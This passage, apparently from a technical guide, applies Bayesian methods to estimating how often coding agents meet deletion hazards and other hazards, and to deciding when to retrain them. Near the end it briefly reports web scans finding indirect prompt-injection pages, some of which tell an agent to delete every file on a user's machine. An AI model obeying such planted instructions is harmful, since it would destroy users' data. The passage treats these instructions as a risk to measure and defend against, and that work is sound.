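Welton, Ades and colleagues (2009) derived limits of this kind for medical trials with a known type of flaw in *Models for potentially biased evidence in meta‐analysis using empirically based priors*. *Investigating and dealing with bias in randomised trials and meta-analyses*, by their co-author Sterne, gives figures for trials that did not reliably hide which treatment the next patient would receive. The figures come from 250 trials in 33 meta-analyses (statistical summaries of trials on the same question). On average, the flaw lowered the odds ratio by 37%, but the bias varied so much that even an enormous trial with this flaw leaves an uncertainty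 of about a factor of 3 in either direction.

Applying these limits can considerably reduce the weight that flawed trials get in a meta-analysis. In a meta-analysis of clozapine, a drug for schizophrenia, 16 of the 21 trials had the flaw, and their combined weight fell from 81% to 37%. In another, on a drug for inducing labour, the weight of the flawed trials fell from 36% to 13%.

### When sources share a bias

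Adding more sources gets around the limit only to the extent that their biases are independent. Suppose ten benchmarks each lead to a search like the one above, with 100 matches and a bias standard deviation of 1.0. If their biases were independent, the ten searches together would count as 9.9 events and have 66% of the weight in the pool. But much of the bias is probably the same in all ten, because the searches may cover the same public logs, use the same labelling model and rely on the same guess about how many matches are harmless.

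If the searches share 80% of their bias variance, the variance of their average is 0.8 + (0.2 + 0.01)/10, or 0.82. The ten searches together then count as 1.2 events and get 19% of the weight, only slightly more than the single search had. An unlimited number of such searches would count as 1.25 events.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied this problem in general. They found that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper limits tend to be remarkably low. If k equally precise sources have errors with a correlation of ρ, they are worth

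k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent sources. This can never exceed 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.5, a hundred sources are worth slightly less than two.

Welton and colleagues' model makes the same distinction. Part of the bias differs from trial to trial within a meta-analysis and averages out as the number of trials grows. Another part affects all the flawed trials in a meta-analysis, so adding more of them cannot reduce it. With Sterne's figures, an unlimited number of very large flawed trials would still leave the estimate uncertain by a factor of about 1.7 in either direction.

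The damage is smaller when different kinds of source share only part of their bias. In the running example, the same model might label the hazards from both the earlier product and staff use. If both sources share a bias component with a standard deviation of 0.3, the estimate stays at 4.7 and its interval widens only from 2.1–10.4 to 2.0–11.0. The shared bias is hard to estimate, so Turner and colleagues treated the biases of different studies as independent. They acknowledge that the biases are probably positively correlated and that the studies should therefore have had even less weight.

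Research on real coding agents has this problem too. Tang and colleagues and the Transluce team both used sessions from SWE-chat, so agreement between their results is weaker evidence than agreement between results from two separate groups of users. Before pooling, the developer should list the likely causes of bias for every source and look for repeats, such as a common dataset, labelling model or counting rule. The developer can then group sources that have mostly the same biases and give each group a single bias term.

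### Discounting a source without shifting it

Drug researchers often use a simpler method, the power prior, to combine a new trial with earlier ones. They raise the likelihood of the old data, D₀, to a power a between 0 and 1:

p(λ | D₀, a) ∝ P(D₀ | λ)ᵃ × p(λ)

A power of 0 discards the old data, and a power of 1 gives them full weight. *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss* (2026) explains that a power *a* between 0 and 1 shrinks the effective sample size to about *a* times the actual size. For Poisson counts, both the events and the exposure are multiplied by *a*. With a power of 0.01, the 100 hazards in 50,000 sessions from the log search count as 1 hazard in 500 sessions.

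That is still a rate of 20 per 10,000. The power prior reduces the influence of a biased source but does not correct its estimate. If the search were the developer's only source and the initial prior were very weak, the estimate would stay near 20, compared with 5 after bias adjustment.

The two methods can still give similar answers. Powers of about 0.01, 0.14 and 0.85 give the three sources the same effective numbers of events as before. Combined, the sources then contribute 6.1 hazards in about 15,400 sessions, or 4.0 per 10,000, which is close to the 4.7 from bias adjustment. The estimates are close by luck, because one source is too high, another is too low, and their errors largely cancel. Without the earlier product, the power prior would give 6.9 per 10,000 and bias adjustment 5.0.

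A fixed power also has no upper limit on a source's weight. If the developer searched a million public sessions and found 2,000 matches, a power of 0.01 would turn them into 20 events, far more than the other two sources provide. To respect the limit, the power has to fall as the number of events n grows:

a = 1/(1 + n × b²)

For the search, b² is 1.0, so this formula gives a power of 0.0099 for 100 events and 0.0005 for 2,000. A developer who calculates the power this way has already judged how uncertain the bias is and might as well estimate its direction too.

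Some versions of the method estimate the power from the data. *Posterior Quantification of Borrowing from Multiple Historical Control Data* (2026) describes models that give each earlier source its own power, depending on how well the source agrees with the new data. A mixture prior usually discounts all the earlier data together, according to *From priors to performance* (2026). Separate powers suit a developer whose sources differ widely in quality. But before release, the closest thing to new data is staff use, and its 2 hazards are too few to judge which of the other sources to trust. A common version of these models also always discounts the old data, even when they agree perfectly with the new. *The Optimal Discounting Parameter* credits Pawel, Aust and Held with the proof of this.

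Another shortcut is to score each source for quality. *A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis* (Villner and Bottai, 2025) describes a scheme that gives randomised trials a weight of 1, studies based on patient registries 0.5 and case series 0.2. More elaborate scores add up the items on a checklist. Sterne mentions 25 such checklists, each with 3 to 34 items, and says that reviewers for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, are now explicitly advised not to use such scores. Many items may have nothing to do with bias, and a score does not show whether a result is too high or too low. A developer who rated benchmarks and logs from 1 to 5 would have the same problems.

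### Are the bias judgements only guesses?

The obvious objection to bias adjustment is that someone has to decide, without supporting data, that the search is 4 times too high. Villner and Bottai warn that if the experts are wrong, their mistakes carry over into the adjusted result.

But leaving out the adjustment is also a guess. Turner, Rhodes and colleagues (2020), in *Agreement was moderate between data-based and opinion-based assessments of biases*, argue that an unadjusted analysis amounts to a very strong opinion that the bias is exactly zero. Excluding a source assumes the opposite, that its bias could be anything. For the log search, both assumptions are less plausible than the assumption that its estimate is between 1.5 and 11 times too high. This is a good argument for making some adjustment, but it doesn't show that people can judge biases well.

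The 2020 study tested that with medical trials. A statistical model had estimated each trial's bias from a large collection of meta-analyses. Researchers paired the trials with the highest and lowest estimated bias in the same meta-analysis. Experts read descriptions of both trials, without the results, and judged which was more biased. In 68% of judgements, they rated the two as equally biased. When they did choose, they agreed with the model 79% of the time about two kinds of flaw: failure to hide the next patient's treatment and failure to keep patients or staff unaware of who got what. They agreed only 59% of the time about the method of randomisation and 56% about missing data, where chance would give 50%. The two better results rest on only 14 and 24 judgements. The model's estimates may also be wrong, so the study measured agreement between two methods, not accuracy.

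Experts seem to do better at judging the typical size of a bias. Rhodes, Savović and colleagues (2019), in *Adjusting trial results for biases in meta‐analysis*, asked 12 experts how much the flaws in each trial had changed its odds ratio. The typical answer was a factor of 0.90 in one meta-analysis and 0.85 in another, compared with 0.85 and 0.81 from data on earlier trials with similar flaws. The experts' ranges were wider than those from the data, which is reassuring because people are often overconfident.

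The same experts disagreed about individual trials. Differences between trials explained only 16% and 19% of the variation in their answers in the two meta-analyses. When the experts could see the distribution of biases from earlier data, the figures rose to between 53% and 81%. Some of that increase may have come from experts staying close to the values they were shown, since none of them gave an answer outside that range.

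The choice between opinion and data made little difference in one meta-analysis but more in another. For antidepressants, the odds ratio was 2.56 without adjustment and between 2.24 and 2.30 with any of five adjustment methods. For a treatment to prevent sepsis in newborns, it was 0.58 without adjustment, 0.67 when adjusted using the experts' judgements and 0.78 when adjusted using the data alone.

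These findings suggest that a developer should ask several people, take the median of their answers, and assume the same bias for similar sources unless there is a clear reason to separate them. They give much less support to the particular numbers in the agent example. The medical flaws changed results by 10% to 20% on average, and the experts could draw on decades of research about them. Judging whether an estimate from a log search is 2 or 8 times too high is much harder. Comparisons with earlier releases could eventually replace some of this guesswork, but for a first release the developer has to allow for it.

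One way is to use a range for each judgement instead of a single value. Raices Cruz, Troffaes and colleagues (2022), in *A robust Bayesian bias-adjusted random effects model for consideration of uncertainty*, did this for four trials of a rheumatoid arthritis drug. They gave each trial a range of possible quality weights, wider where the risk of bias was unclear, and repeated the analysis across all the combinations. The estimated effect on the log scale was 1.47 without adjustment and between 1.36 and 1.64 with it. Their model assumes that biases are equally likely to go either way, so its ranges cover only how much weight each trial gets, whereas in the agent example the direction of each bias matters more.

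The central estimate ranges from 3.4 to 6.2 hazards per 10,000 sessions if the log search could be anywhere from 2 to 8 times too high and the earlier product anywhere from accurate to 2 times too low. Doubling all three bias standard deviations while keeping the expected biases the same barely changes the central estimate, but widens its 95% interval to between 1.3 and 17. Staff use then has the largest weight, at 49%.

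The economist Charles Manski goes further and uses no probabilities. According to Villner and Bottai, he gives each study an interval that should contain the true value and keeps only the values that all the intervals share. If the estimate from the search is between 3 and 20 times too high, the frequency is between 1 and 6.7. If the estimate from the earlier product is at most 3 times too low, the frequency is between 3 and 9. Ignoring sampling error, if both assumptions are right, the frequency is between 3 and 6.7. If the intervals had not overlapped, at least one of the limits would have been wrong. But a single limit that is too tight can exclude the true frequency, however good the other sources are.

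The central estimates run from 3.4 to 6.2, all above the break-even point of 3.3, so they favour asking before a deletion, though the lowest only just does. The ranges also show which judgement most needs checking. Varying only the bias of the log search, from 2 to 8 times too high, moves the estimate between 4.2 and 5.3. Varying only the bias of the earlier product moves it between 3.8 and 5.5, even though the range assumed for that bias is much narrower, because the earlier product has more than half the weight. The developer would therefore learn more by finding out how many hazards the earlier product's sandbox had prevented than by refining the search.

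## When can one product or kind of hazard inform another?

A company that develops a coding agent often builds several products on it, such as a command-line tool, an editor plug-in and a code review service. Suppose the newest product has had no deletion hazards in 2,000 sessions, while an older one has had 40 in 200,000. Estimating each product's rate separately gives 0 per 10,000 sessions for the new product and 2 for the older one. The estimate of 0 would give the hazard no importance weight when the developer trains the new product's agent. Pooling the counts gives both products an estimate of 1.98, even though their rates may differ greatly. A hierarchical model gives estimates between these extremes, and the counts from all the products determine how far each estimate moves towards the shared average.

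### A distribution of frequencies

In a hierarchical model, each product i has its own hazard frequency, and those frequencies are draws from a common distribution:

nᵢ ~ Poisson(λᵢEᵢ), λᵢ ~ gamma(α, β)

The developer also has to estimate α and β. Suppose for now that the common distribution is gamma(2, 0.5). It has the same shape and rate as the expert's prior, but it describes how much real products differ, whereas the prior expressed uncertainty about one product. Under this distribution, about one product in 20 has a frequency below 0.7 per 10,000 sessions, and about one in 20 has a frequency above 9.5.

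Given the common distribution, the usual update for a single rate gives each product's estimate. The new product's estimate is (2 + 0)/(0.5 + 0.2), or 2.9 per 10,000 sessions. The older product's is (2 + 40)/(0.5 + 20), or 2.05, barely different from its observed rate of 2.0. This pull towards the group average is called shrinkage. The group average of 4 has 71% of the weight in the new product's estimate, which uses 2,000 sessions, and 2.4% in the older product's, which uses 200,000.

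Shrinkage makes estimates more accurate on average. If hazard frequencies vary across products according to gamma(2, 0.5), the typical (root-mean-square) error after 2,000 sessions is 4.5 per 10,000 sessions for a product's own rate and 2.4 for the shrunken estimate. After 200,000 sessions, the two errors are almost equal. However, shrinkage can make the estimate less accurate for an unusual product. A product with a true frequency of 20 per 10,000 sessions will meet about 4 hazards in its first 2,000 sessions, which gives a shrunken estimate of only 8.6.

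The industry prior in the nuclear handbook's example, gamma(1.53, 10.63), can serve as such a common distribution. It describes how often plants have one kind of initiating event, an event that could start an accident. It implies that about 5% of plants have fewer than 0.017 events per year and 5% have more than 0.37, a 21-fold range. If the plant in the example had recorded no events in its 4.89 years, using the prior would have raised its estimated rate from 0 to 0.10 per year. If it had recorded three, using the prior would have lowered the estimate from 0.61 to 0.29.

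The same model can describe customers within one product. In the earlier example of 500 customers, a few had most of the hazards, and the negative binomial's φ was 67. The shape of the common distribution is 1/φ, or 0.015, and the average across customers then carries only as much weight as 25 sessions. After 100 sessions, the estimate would be 1.2 hazards per 10,000 sessions for a customer with no hazards and 81 for a customer with one. When groups differ this much, data from one group is of very little use for estimating another's rate.

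### Exchangeability

The model assumes that the products are exchangeable, meaning that nothing the developer knows in advance sets one apart. A practical test is whether swapping the products' names before seeing any counts would change any of the developer's predictions. Exchangeable products can still have very different frequencies, as long as the developer cannot say beforehand which will be higher.

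Suppose nine products work only on files in a project folder, while a tenth also holds the credentials for a production database. The developer would expect more deletion hazards in the tenth, because it can destroy data that the others cannot reach. If the tenth product has no hazards in its first 2,000 sessions, the common distribution gives an estimate of 2.9 hazards per 10,000 sessions. That is below the earlier break-even point of 3.3, so the agent would delete without asking in the product where mistakes would probably do the most harm.

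A covariate, which is a known characteristic of each group, can repair the model. Let xᵢ be 1 for products with database credentials and 0 for the rest, and let the average frequency be

mean of λᵢ = μ × f^(xᵢ)

Here μ is the average for products without credentials, and f is the factor by which credentials multiply it. If μ is 4 and f is 4, products with credentials have an average of 16. If the shape stays at 2, their distribution is gamma(2, 0.125), and the estimate after 2,000 sessions with no hazardous situations is 2/0.325, or 6.2. Exchangeability now has to hold only among products with the same credentials.

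The factor f is hard to estimate. If several products have credentials and several do not, the developer can estimate it from their counts. If only one product has credentials, its own record is the only direct evidence, and 2,000 sessions without a hazard are weak evidence, so the developer needs expert judgement. Suppose the experts consider factors of 2, 4 and 8 equally likely. The clean record makes the smaller factors more plausible, and the estimate becomes 5.3.

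Session length, sandbox settings and the users' line of work are also reasonable covariates, but ten products can support only one or two of them. With more, the model can fit the existing products well and still predict a new one badly. Products may also use different counting rules or labelling models, and the developer should correct for those differences before fitting the model. Otherwise they will be mistaken for real variation in hazard frequency.

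### Testing whether groups may be pooled

If the products all had the same frequency, the developer could simply add their counts. The nuclear handbook checks this with Pearson's chi-squared test, which compares each group's count nᵢ with the count eᵢ expected if all the groups shared one rate:

X² = Σ (nᵢ − eᵢ)²/eᵢ

Suppose four products have 10,000 sessions each and 1, 3, 3 and 9 deletion hazards. The shared rate would give 4 hazards per product, so X² is (9 + 1 + 1 + 25)/4 = 9. With four products, a value this high would occur only about 3% of the time if the frequencies were equal, so the developer should not pool the products.

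The test assumes that hazards are independent. If one customer's nightly script caused most of the 9 hazards, the products may not differ. Dividing X² by the ratio of variance to mean within products roughly corrects for this. With a ratio of 5, as in the earlier customer data, X² falls to 1.8, which is typical for four products with equal frequencies.

The test result also depends heavily on the amount of data. If two products have true frequencies of 2 and 6 per 10,000 and only 5,000 sessions each, the test detects this threefold difference about 14% of the time. With 5 million sessions each, it would flag counts of 1,000 and 1,100, though a 10% difference would rarely affect a decision. A high p-value is therefore a poor reason to pool small groups. A hierarchical model avoids the yes-or-no choice of whether to pool by pooling groups almost completely when their counts are similar and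 very little when they are far apart. The test is still useful as a quick warning that some product may need a covariate.

### Estimating the common distribution from a few groups

One way to find the common distribution is to fit it to the counts and then treat it as known, which statisticians call empirical Bayes. For products with equal exposure, the variance of the counts should be about m + m²/α, where m is the average count. The four products have an average of 4 and a variance of 12, so 12 = 4 + 16/α and α = 2. Dividing α by the average gives β = 0.5, so the fitted distribution is the same gamma(2, 0.5) as before.

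But four counts cannot determine the shape reliably. If the average is held at 4 per 10,000, these counts are almost equally probable under shapes of 2, 4 and 8. The choice still affects the estimates, especially for the product with 9 hazards:

| Shape of the common distribution | Probability of the counts, relative to a shape of 4 | Estimate for 1 hazard | Estimate for 3 hazards | Estimate for 9 hazards |
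|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 7.3 |
| 8 | 0.87 | 3.0 | 3.7 | 5.7 |

Empirical Bayes uses only one row, so its intervals are too narrow. In a fully Bayesian analysis, the developer gives the common distribution its own prior. For example, the developer could treat all 15 combinations of three averages (2, 4 and 8) and five shapes (0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8) as equally likely. After the update with the four counts, no shape has a probability above 27%. For a fifth product with no data, the 90% interval runs from 0.4 to 11.6 per 10,000, compared with 0.7 to 9.5 under empirical Bayes.

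Empirical Bayes can be much more wrong when a few counts happen to be close together. If the four products had 3, 4, 4 and 5 hazards, the variance would be 0.67, less than the Poisson distribution alone would produce. The fit would then imply that all products have the same hazard frequency. The developer would predict a frequency between about 2.5 and 5.8 for a fifth product, as if that product had 40,000 sessions of its own.

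With dozens of products, the two methods usually give similar answers, and empirical Bayes is simpler. With four or five, the developer should put a prior on the common distribution and try more than one prior, because the counts will not correct a poor choice.

### From one kind of hazard to another

Different kinds of hazard are rarely exchangeable. By the earlier rough calculation, for example, an agent meets fewer than 0.02 of the most harmful hidden web instructions per 10,000 sessions, compared with 4 deletion hazards. A common distribution broad enough to cover both rates would have very little weight. With a mean of 4 and a shape of 0.2, for instance, it would count as only 500 sessions of data.

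Differences between products may carry over better from one kind of hazard to another. If one product's users often give vague instructions, hazardous deletions and hazardous overwrites may both be more frequent. Suppose a product has twice the usual frequency of deletion hazards and the developer wants to predict its overwrite hazards. If the two kinds of hazard were perfectly correlated across products, the best guess would also be twice the usual frequency. At a correlation of 0.5 on the log scale, with the same spread for both kinds, it would be about 1.4 times. With no correlation, the deletion count would not help predict overwrites.

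The developer has to estimate that correlation across products, and most companies have too few products to do so. The common cause should also be plausible. Vague requests could explain both deletions and overwrites, but they have little to do with hidden instructions on web pages. Banks face a similar problem with different kinds of loss, and *Dynamic operational risk* (2009) combines expert opinions with loss data in a model that allows for dependence between risks.

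### A bank's own losses, other banks' losses and expert opinion

Under the Basel II rules, banks that used their own models had to estimate how often they would lose money through failed processes, human error, faulty systems or outside events. The rules divided these losses into 56 combinations of eight business lines and seven risk types, and a single bank might have few or no losses in some of them. Banks therefore supplemented their own loss data with other banks' losses and their own experts' opinions. For an agent developer, the matching sources are the product's own telemetry, data from other products and the expert's estimate.

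*The Structural Modelling of Operational Risk via Bayesian inference* (Shevchenko and Wüthrich, 2006) reports that banks often combined these sources using weights that someone had simply chosen. It gives the example of a loss that occurs once in 100 years on average but happens in the first two years of a bank's records. The estimate from the bank's own data alone is one loss every two years. If the prior has a mean of one loss per 100 years and a shape of 1, the updated estimate is 2/102 losses per year, or about one in 50 years.

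That model joins only two sources at a time. Lambrigger, Shevchenko and Wüthrich (2007), in *The Quantification of Operational Risk using Internal Data, Relevant External Data*, extended it to all three. Industry data provide a gamma distribution for how the loss frequency varies between banks. The bank's own losses follow a Poisson distribution, with a scaling factor for its size, which does the same job as a covariate. Each expert's estimate is a draw from a gamma distribution centred on the bank's true frequency. For m experts with an average estimate of x̄, the posterior is

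p(λ | data) ∝ λ^(α + n − mc − 1) × e^(−(β + E)λ − mcx̄/λ)

The experts' typical relative error is 1/√c, so a larger c means they are more precise. The term with 1/λ makes frequencies far below the experts' estimates improbable. Each new year of losses changes only n and E, so the experts' influence fades as the data accumulate. The resulting distribution is no longer gamma, but a computer can easily calculate its mean.

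In the running example, suppose the other products give a gamma(2, 0.5) prior, and an expert with a typical error of 50% (c = 4) estimates 6 hazards per 10,000 sessions. After a pilot of 2,000 sessions with no hazards, the estimate is 4.9, compared with 2.9 without the expert. If the next 50,000 sessions contain 30 hazards, the estimate rises to 5.7. If the expert had said 1 instead of 6, the estimate would have been 1.6 after the pilot and 5.1 after the deployment data. The expert's opinion matters a great deal after the pilot, but even a badly wrong one has a limited effect once 30 hazards have been observed.

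The worked example in *The Quantification of Operational Risk using Internal Data, Relevant External Data* shows the same pattern, using 15 years of simulated losses at a bank with a true rate of 0.6 per year. The first four years have no losses, so the bank's own average stays at zero, while the estimate that combines the bank's data, external data and expert opinion is much steadier and closer to the true rate. The combined estimate also does better than the alternatives in the early years when the expert's estimate is too low. However, this is only one simulated record, generated under the model's own assumptions about how losses occur.

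The model assumes that the experts' estimates are unbiased and independent of one another and of the bank's own data. Lambrigger and colleagues note that only the regulator might be able to recognise a bias, because it alone sees the whole market. They also suggest estimating c from how closely the experts agree, by dividing their average estimate by the standard deviation and squaring the result. Three experts who say 5, 6 and 7 would then have c = 36, and together they would carry as much weight as 108 hazardous situations, or about 180,000 sessions. That is far too much for three colleagues whose estimates are unlikely to be independent. A developer should set c from the experts' past accuracy, or choose a low value if there is no record.

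The external data can be biased too. Shevchenko and Wüthrich point out that loss databases usually leave out banks that collapsed. Similarly, if a company's analysis leaves out a product that was withdrawn after destroying customers' data, the common distribution will make a new product look safer than it is likely to be.

### A system with no operating history

A completely new product has no record of its own, and it may not be exchangeable with any existing product. Engineers who design new reactors have the same problem with safety systems that nobody has yet operated. Vedros (2014), in *System Initiating Event Frequency Estimation using Uncertain Data*, written at the reactor company NuScale Power, combines several partial analogues for such a system. The example is an imaginary system made of pipes, with invented data:

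| Source | Mean failures per million years | 90% interval | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A similar system in operating records | 4.4 | 0.56 to 11 | 0.3 |
| Pipe ruptures and weld failures, added together | 89 | 5.9 to 260 | 0.4 |
| A study of another way the whole system could fail | 14 | 2.8 to 31 | 0.3 |
| Combined | 41 | 1.2 to 180 | – |

The analyst chooses the weights according to how well each source fits the new design and should record the reasons. The computer then repeatedly picks a source, using the weights as probabilities, and draws a frequency from that source's distribution. Because the result is a mixture, its interval covers most of the disagreement between the sources. Weighting the sources by precision, as if all three measured the same quantity, would give a narrower interval. The second source contributes 87% of the combined mean, so the mean depends mainly on that source's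 estimate and its weight of 0.4.

A developer could do the same for a new agent that manages cloud servers. One analogue would be the existing coding agent, with its gamma(2, 0.5) distribution. Another would be a sum of separate sources of hazards, such as requests to delete a server whose name the agent cannot find and hazards that the agent creates itself. If this sum gives a gamma(2, 0.1) distribution, with a mean of 20 hazards per 10,000 sessions, and the two analogues get equal weight, the combined mean is 12.

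Vedros fits a single lognormal distribution to the mixture and suggests using it as the prior once operating data arrive. That is convenient, but keeping the analogues separate is better because we can then use the first counts to tell which one fits. If the cloud agent meets no hazards in its first 1,000 sessions, the weight on the coding agent rises from 50% to 74%, and the estimate falls to 5.1. If it meets three, the weight on the sum of parts rises to 91%, and the estimate becomes 23.

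## How quickly should the estimate and the training weights follow new counts?

So far, the calculations have treated the hazard frequency as fixed and given old and new counts equal weight, but real frequencies change. Google's threat intelligence teams searched several monthly versions of Common Crawl, each with 2 to 3 billion pages, for phrases typical of indirect prompt injection. Gemini then classified each match as a real attempt or part of an article about the subject, and people reviewed the results. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Some of the malicious pages contained instructions meant to make an agent delete every file on the user's machine.

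That is about 2.1% a week, enough to triple the number of cases in a year. Google gives no counts, so it is hard to judge how much of the rise is real. An increase from 25 cases to 33 could easily be chance, but one from 1,000 to 1,320 is much harder to explain that way unless a few large sites accounted for most of it. The scans also measure cases on the web, which may grow faster or slower than the cases agents read.

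Individual pages change too. Khodayari and colleagues found hidden instructions on pages in October 2025, then looked up older copies of those pages. Of the pages with a copy from a year earlier, 66% already had the instruction then, and 93% of those with a copy from three months earlier did. These figures suggest slow change, but they leave out pages that had removed an instruction before October. In January 2026, the researchers reopened the pages with instructions inside HTML elements and found that about 34% of those instructions were gone.

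Deletion hazards can change faster, because a new model or default sandbox setting affects every session at once, and users change how they work as they gain experience. A developer therefore needs a way to give old counts less weight.

### Discounting old counts

The simplest method multiplies the old events and the old exposure by a discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, before adding each week's data:

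new shape = δ × old shape + n

new rate = δ × old rate + E

With δ = 0.9, last week's data count for 90% of their original value, and data from ten weeks ago for 35%. If the agent has 10,000 sessions a week, the gamma distribution's rate parameter settles at 10, so the estimate is based on the equivalent of 100,000 sessions however long the product has been in use. At 4 hazards a week, the distribution settles around gamma(40, 10). A week with 9 hazards then gives a shape of 0.9 × 40 + 9 = 45 and leaves the rate parameter at 10, so the estimate rises from 4 to 4.5 hazards a week. With δ = 0.5, the distribution settles around gamma(8, 2), and the same week raises the estimate to 6.5.

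A lower factor follows real changes faster but also follows more of the noise. If the developer expects m events a week, the random variation in the estimate, relative to its average, is

√[(1 − δ) / ((1 + δ) × m)]

For m = 4, the choice looks like this:

| Discount factor | Sessions remembered | Random variation | Weeks to close half of a sudden change | Shortfall if the frequency grows by 32% every 13 weeks |
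|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20,000 | 29% | 1 | 2% |
| 0.8 | 50,000 | 17% | 3 | 8% |
| 0.9 | 100,000 | 11% | 7 | 16% |
| 0.95 | 200,000 | 8% | 14 | 29% |

A developer who never discounts old counts would have 208 events after a year, giving the estimate a random variation of only 7%. But if the rate then changed suddenly, the estimate would take another year to move halfway to the new rate.

Rarer hazards need a higher factor. If the frequency grew as fast as the malicious pages in Google's scans, the factor with the smallest typical error would be about 0.7 for a hazard with 40 events a week, about 0.85 for one with 4, and about 0.93 for one with 0.4. Clustered events also need a higher factor. If the variance of the counts is five times their mean, as in the earlier example of 500 customers, the random variation at a factor of 0.9 rises from 11% to 26%.

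The factor's effect also depends on the time between updates. Vatn (2024), in *Procedures for updating test intervals based on experience data*, applies the same method to safety equipment on industrial sites, with a factor of 0.9 at each update. (The printed formula multiplies old failures by 0.0, evidently a misprint.) Vatn suggests updating about every three years, so old data lose half their weight in about 20 years, compared with about 7 weeks if updates are weekly. A developer who switches from weekly to daily updates has to change a factor of 0.9 to about 0.985 to discount old data at the same rate.

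Discounting eventually erases the prior, which causes a further problem for rare hazards. Suppose a hazard occurs once in 100,000 sessions, and the estimate starts at the correct 0.1 per 10,000. There is a 14% chance of seeing none in 20 weeks. If that happens, a discount factor of 0.9 leaves only 12% of the original shape parameter, and the estimate falls to 0.012 although the hazard's frequency has not changed. The developer can preserve the prior by discounting only the counts and adding the prior back in full at each update. With a prior of gamma(0.5, 5), the estimate after the same 20 weeks would be about 0.04.

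### Waiting for a jump

With change detection, the developer instead keeps all the old counts until a new one is too surprising, then discards them and starts again. For a hazard that averages 4 events a week, the developer might set the alarm to go off at 10 or more. Even if the rate hasn't changed, a count that high occurs by chance about once in 120 weeks, so a developer who tracks 50 such hazards would get a false alarm every two or three weeks.

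This rule is good at detecting large jumps. On average, it detects a tripling of the frequency to 12 in 1.3 weeks and a doubling to 8 in 3.5 weeks, but a rise of 32% takes 23 weeks. By then, discounting with a factor of 0.9 would have closed over 90% of the gap between the estimate and the new frequency. Testing the total over several weeks would detect smaller changes but take longer to detect large ones.

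Resetting also makes the next estimate too high, because the week that sets off an alarm has an unusually high count. If the true frequency is 8 hazards a week, weeks with 10 or more average 11.5, so a developer who keeps only the alarm week's data will overestimate the frequency by more than 40% on average. Adding the expert's gamma(2, 0.5) prior back lowers the average estimate to 9.

Combining the two methods is therefore sensible. The developer can discount old counts every week and, after an alarm, read the sessions to check whether a real change caused it. If so, the developer can multiply the old counts once more by 0.5 or less to forget them faster. If the developer already knows that something has changed, it can reduce the weight of old counts without waiting for an alarm. A new sandbox setting makes much of the old data irrelevant on the day it takes effect. A new model mostly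 affects the hazards that the agent creates itself, so old counts of ambiguous user requests can keep more of their weight.

### When is a new estimate worth a training run?

The estimate can be updated every week with almost no effort, but the agent changes only when the developer retrains it. In the running example, early deployment data raised the estimate from the expert's 4 hazards per 10,000 sessions to 5.6. With a training share of 5%, the importance weight rises from 0.008 to 0.00056/0.05, or about 0.011.

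A 40% increase may not change what the agent should do. Under the earlier assumptions, asking before a deletion is worthwhile when the frequency is above 3.3 hazards per 10,000 sessions. Asking was already the better choice under the old weight, and under the gamma(32, 5.7) posterior there is only a 0.4% chance that the true frequency is below 3.3, so retraining would gain almost nothing.

A weight is materially wrong if it leads the agent to a worse policy than the correct weight would. A revision rule can compare the probability of such an error with the cost of fixing it. The developer should retrain before the next planned run if

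[p × D − (1 − p) × D′] × H > C

Here p is the posterior probability that the current weight is materially wrong. D is the average loss per 10,000 sessions from keeping a materially wrong weight, and D′ is the average loss from changing a weight that was right. H is the exposure until the next planned run, in units of 10,000 sessions, and C is the cost of retraining and retesting.

Suppose instead that the developer had trained the agent after the clean pilot, when the estimate was 2.86, so the agent deletes without asking. Under the new posterior, p is 99.6%. Per 10,000 sessions, users lose 5.6 × 600 minutes if the agent doesn't ask and 2,000 minutes if it does, so the expected gain from retraining is about 23 hours. Let C be equivalent to 400 hours, and let the next planned run be 13 weeks away. At 10,000 sessions a week, retraining now would save about 300 hours, which is less than C, so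 the developer should wait. At 100,000 sessions a week, it would save about 3,000 hours, which is well above C.

A high probability of error doesn't justify retraining by itself. With a posterior of gamma(14, 4), an agent that doesn't ask has a 54% chance of having the wrong policy. But the mean of 3.5 is so close to the break-even point that retraining would save only 1.7 hours per 10,000 sessions. Even at 100,000 sessions a week, the developer should wait. But one training run can correct the weights of all 50 kinds of hazard, so the developer should add up the gains across hazards before comparing them with C.

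Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, study the same trade-off for classifiers. They add the cost of each retraining to the cost of the model's errors and look for the schedule with the lowest total. They also prove a limit on how often retraining can be worthwhile. If there are T opportunities to retrain, the best schedule uses at most

T − √(α/L)

of them. In this formula, α is the cost of retraining divided by the cost of getting every prediction wrong for one period, and L is the most that one more period of data can change the error rate. With 12 monthly opportunities, α = 1.2 and L = 0.01, the limit is 1.05, so the developer should retrain at most once a year.

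Their own method forecasts how well the current model and a retrained one would perform, and accounts for the uncertainty in these forecasts. It beat the existing methods on seven datasets. Methods that retrain whenever they detect a change did well when retraining took few resources, but they retrained far too often when it took many.

The opposite can also happen. Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, compared three policies in 3,933 simulated runs, each with a fixed budget of 5, 10 or 20 retrainings. One policy retrained on a fixed schedule. Another retrained when recent errors passed a threshold. The last used ADWIN, a detector that compares the error rates in older and newer stretches of data. When the model stayed frozen between retrainings, the accuracy after the change on simulated data was as follows:

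| Policy | Sudden change | Gradual change | Recurring change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| No retraining | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The threshold policy used most of its budget responding to noise before anything had changed. ADWIN responded too rarely and used only 30% of its budget under gradual change. The threshold policy's advantage under recurring change could be due to chance. On a set of fraud records, however, ADWIN used up its budget on false alarms in 51 of 54 trial settings, which Dasari attributes to the rarity of fraud. Deletion hazards are even rarer, occurring in 0.04% of sessions, while fraud made up 3.5% of those records. A developer should therefore test any such detector on past counts before using it to start training runs.

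Both studies treat detecting a change and deciding to retrain as separate problems. A detector may flag a change with high confidence when it is too small to matter, or miss one that wastes thousands of hours of users' time. For an agent, a fixed schedule with the revision rule for exceptional cases seems a sensible default.

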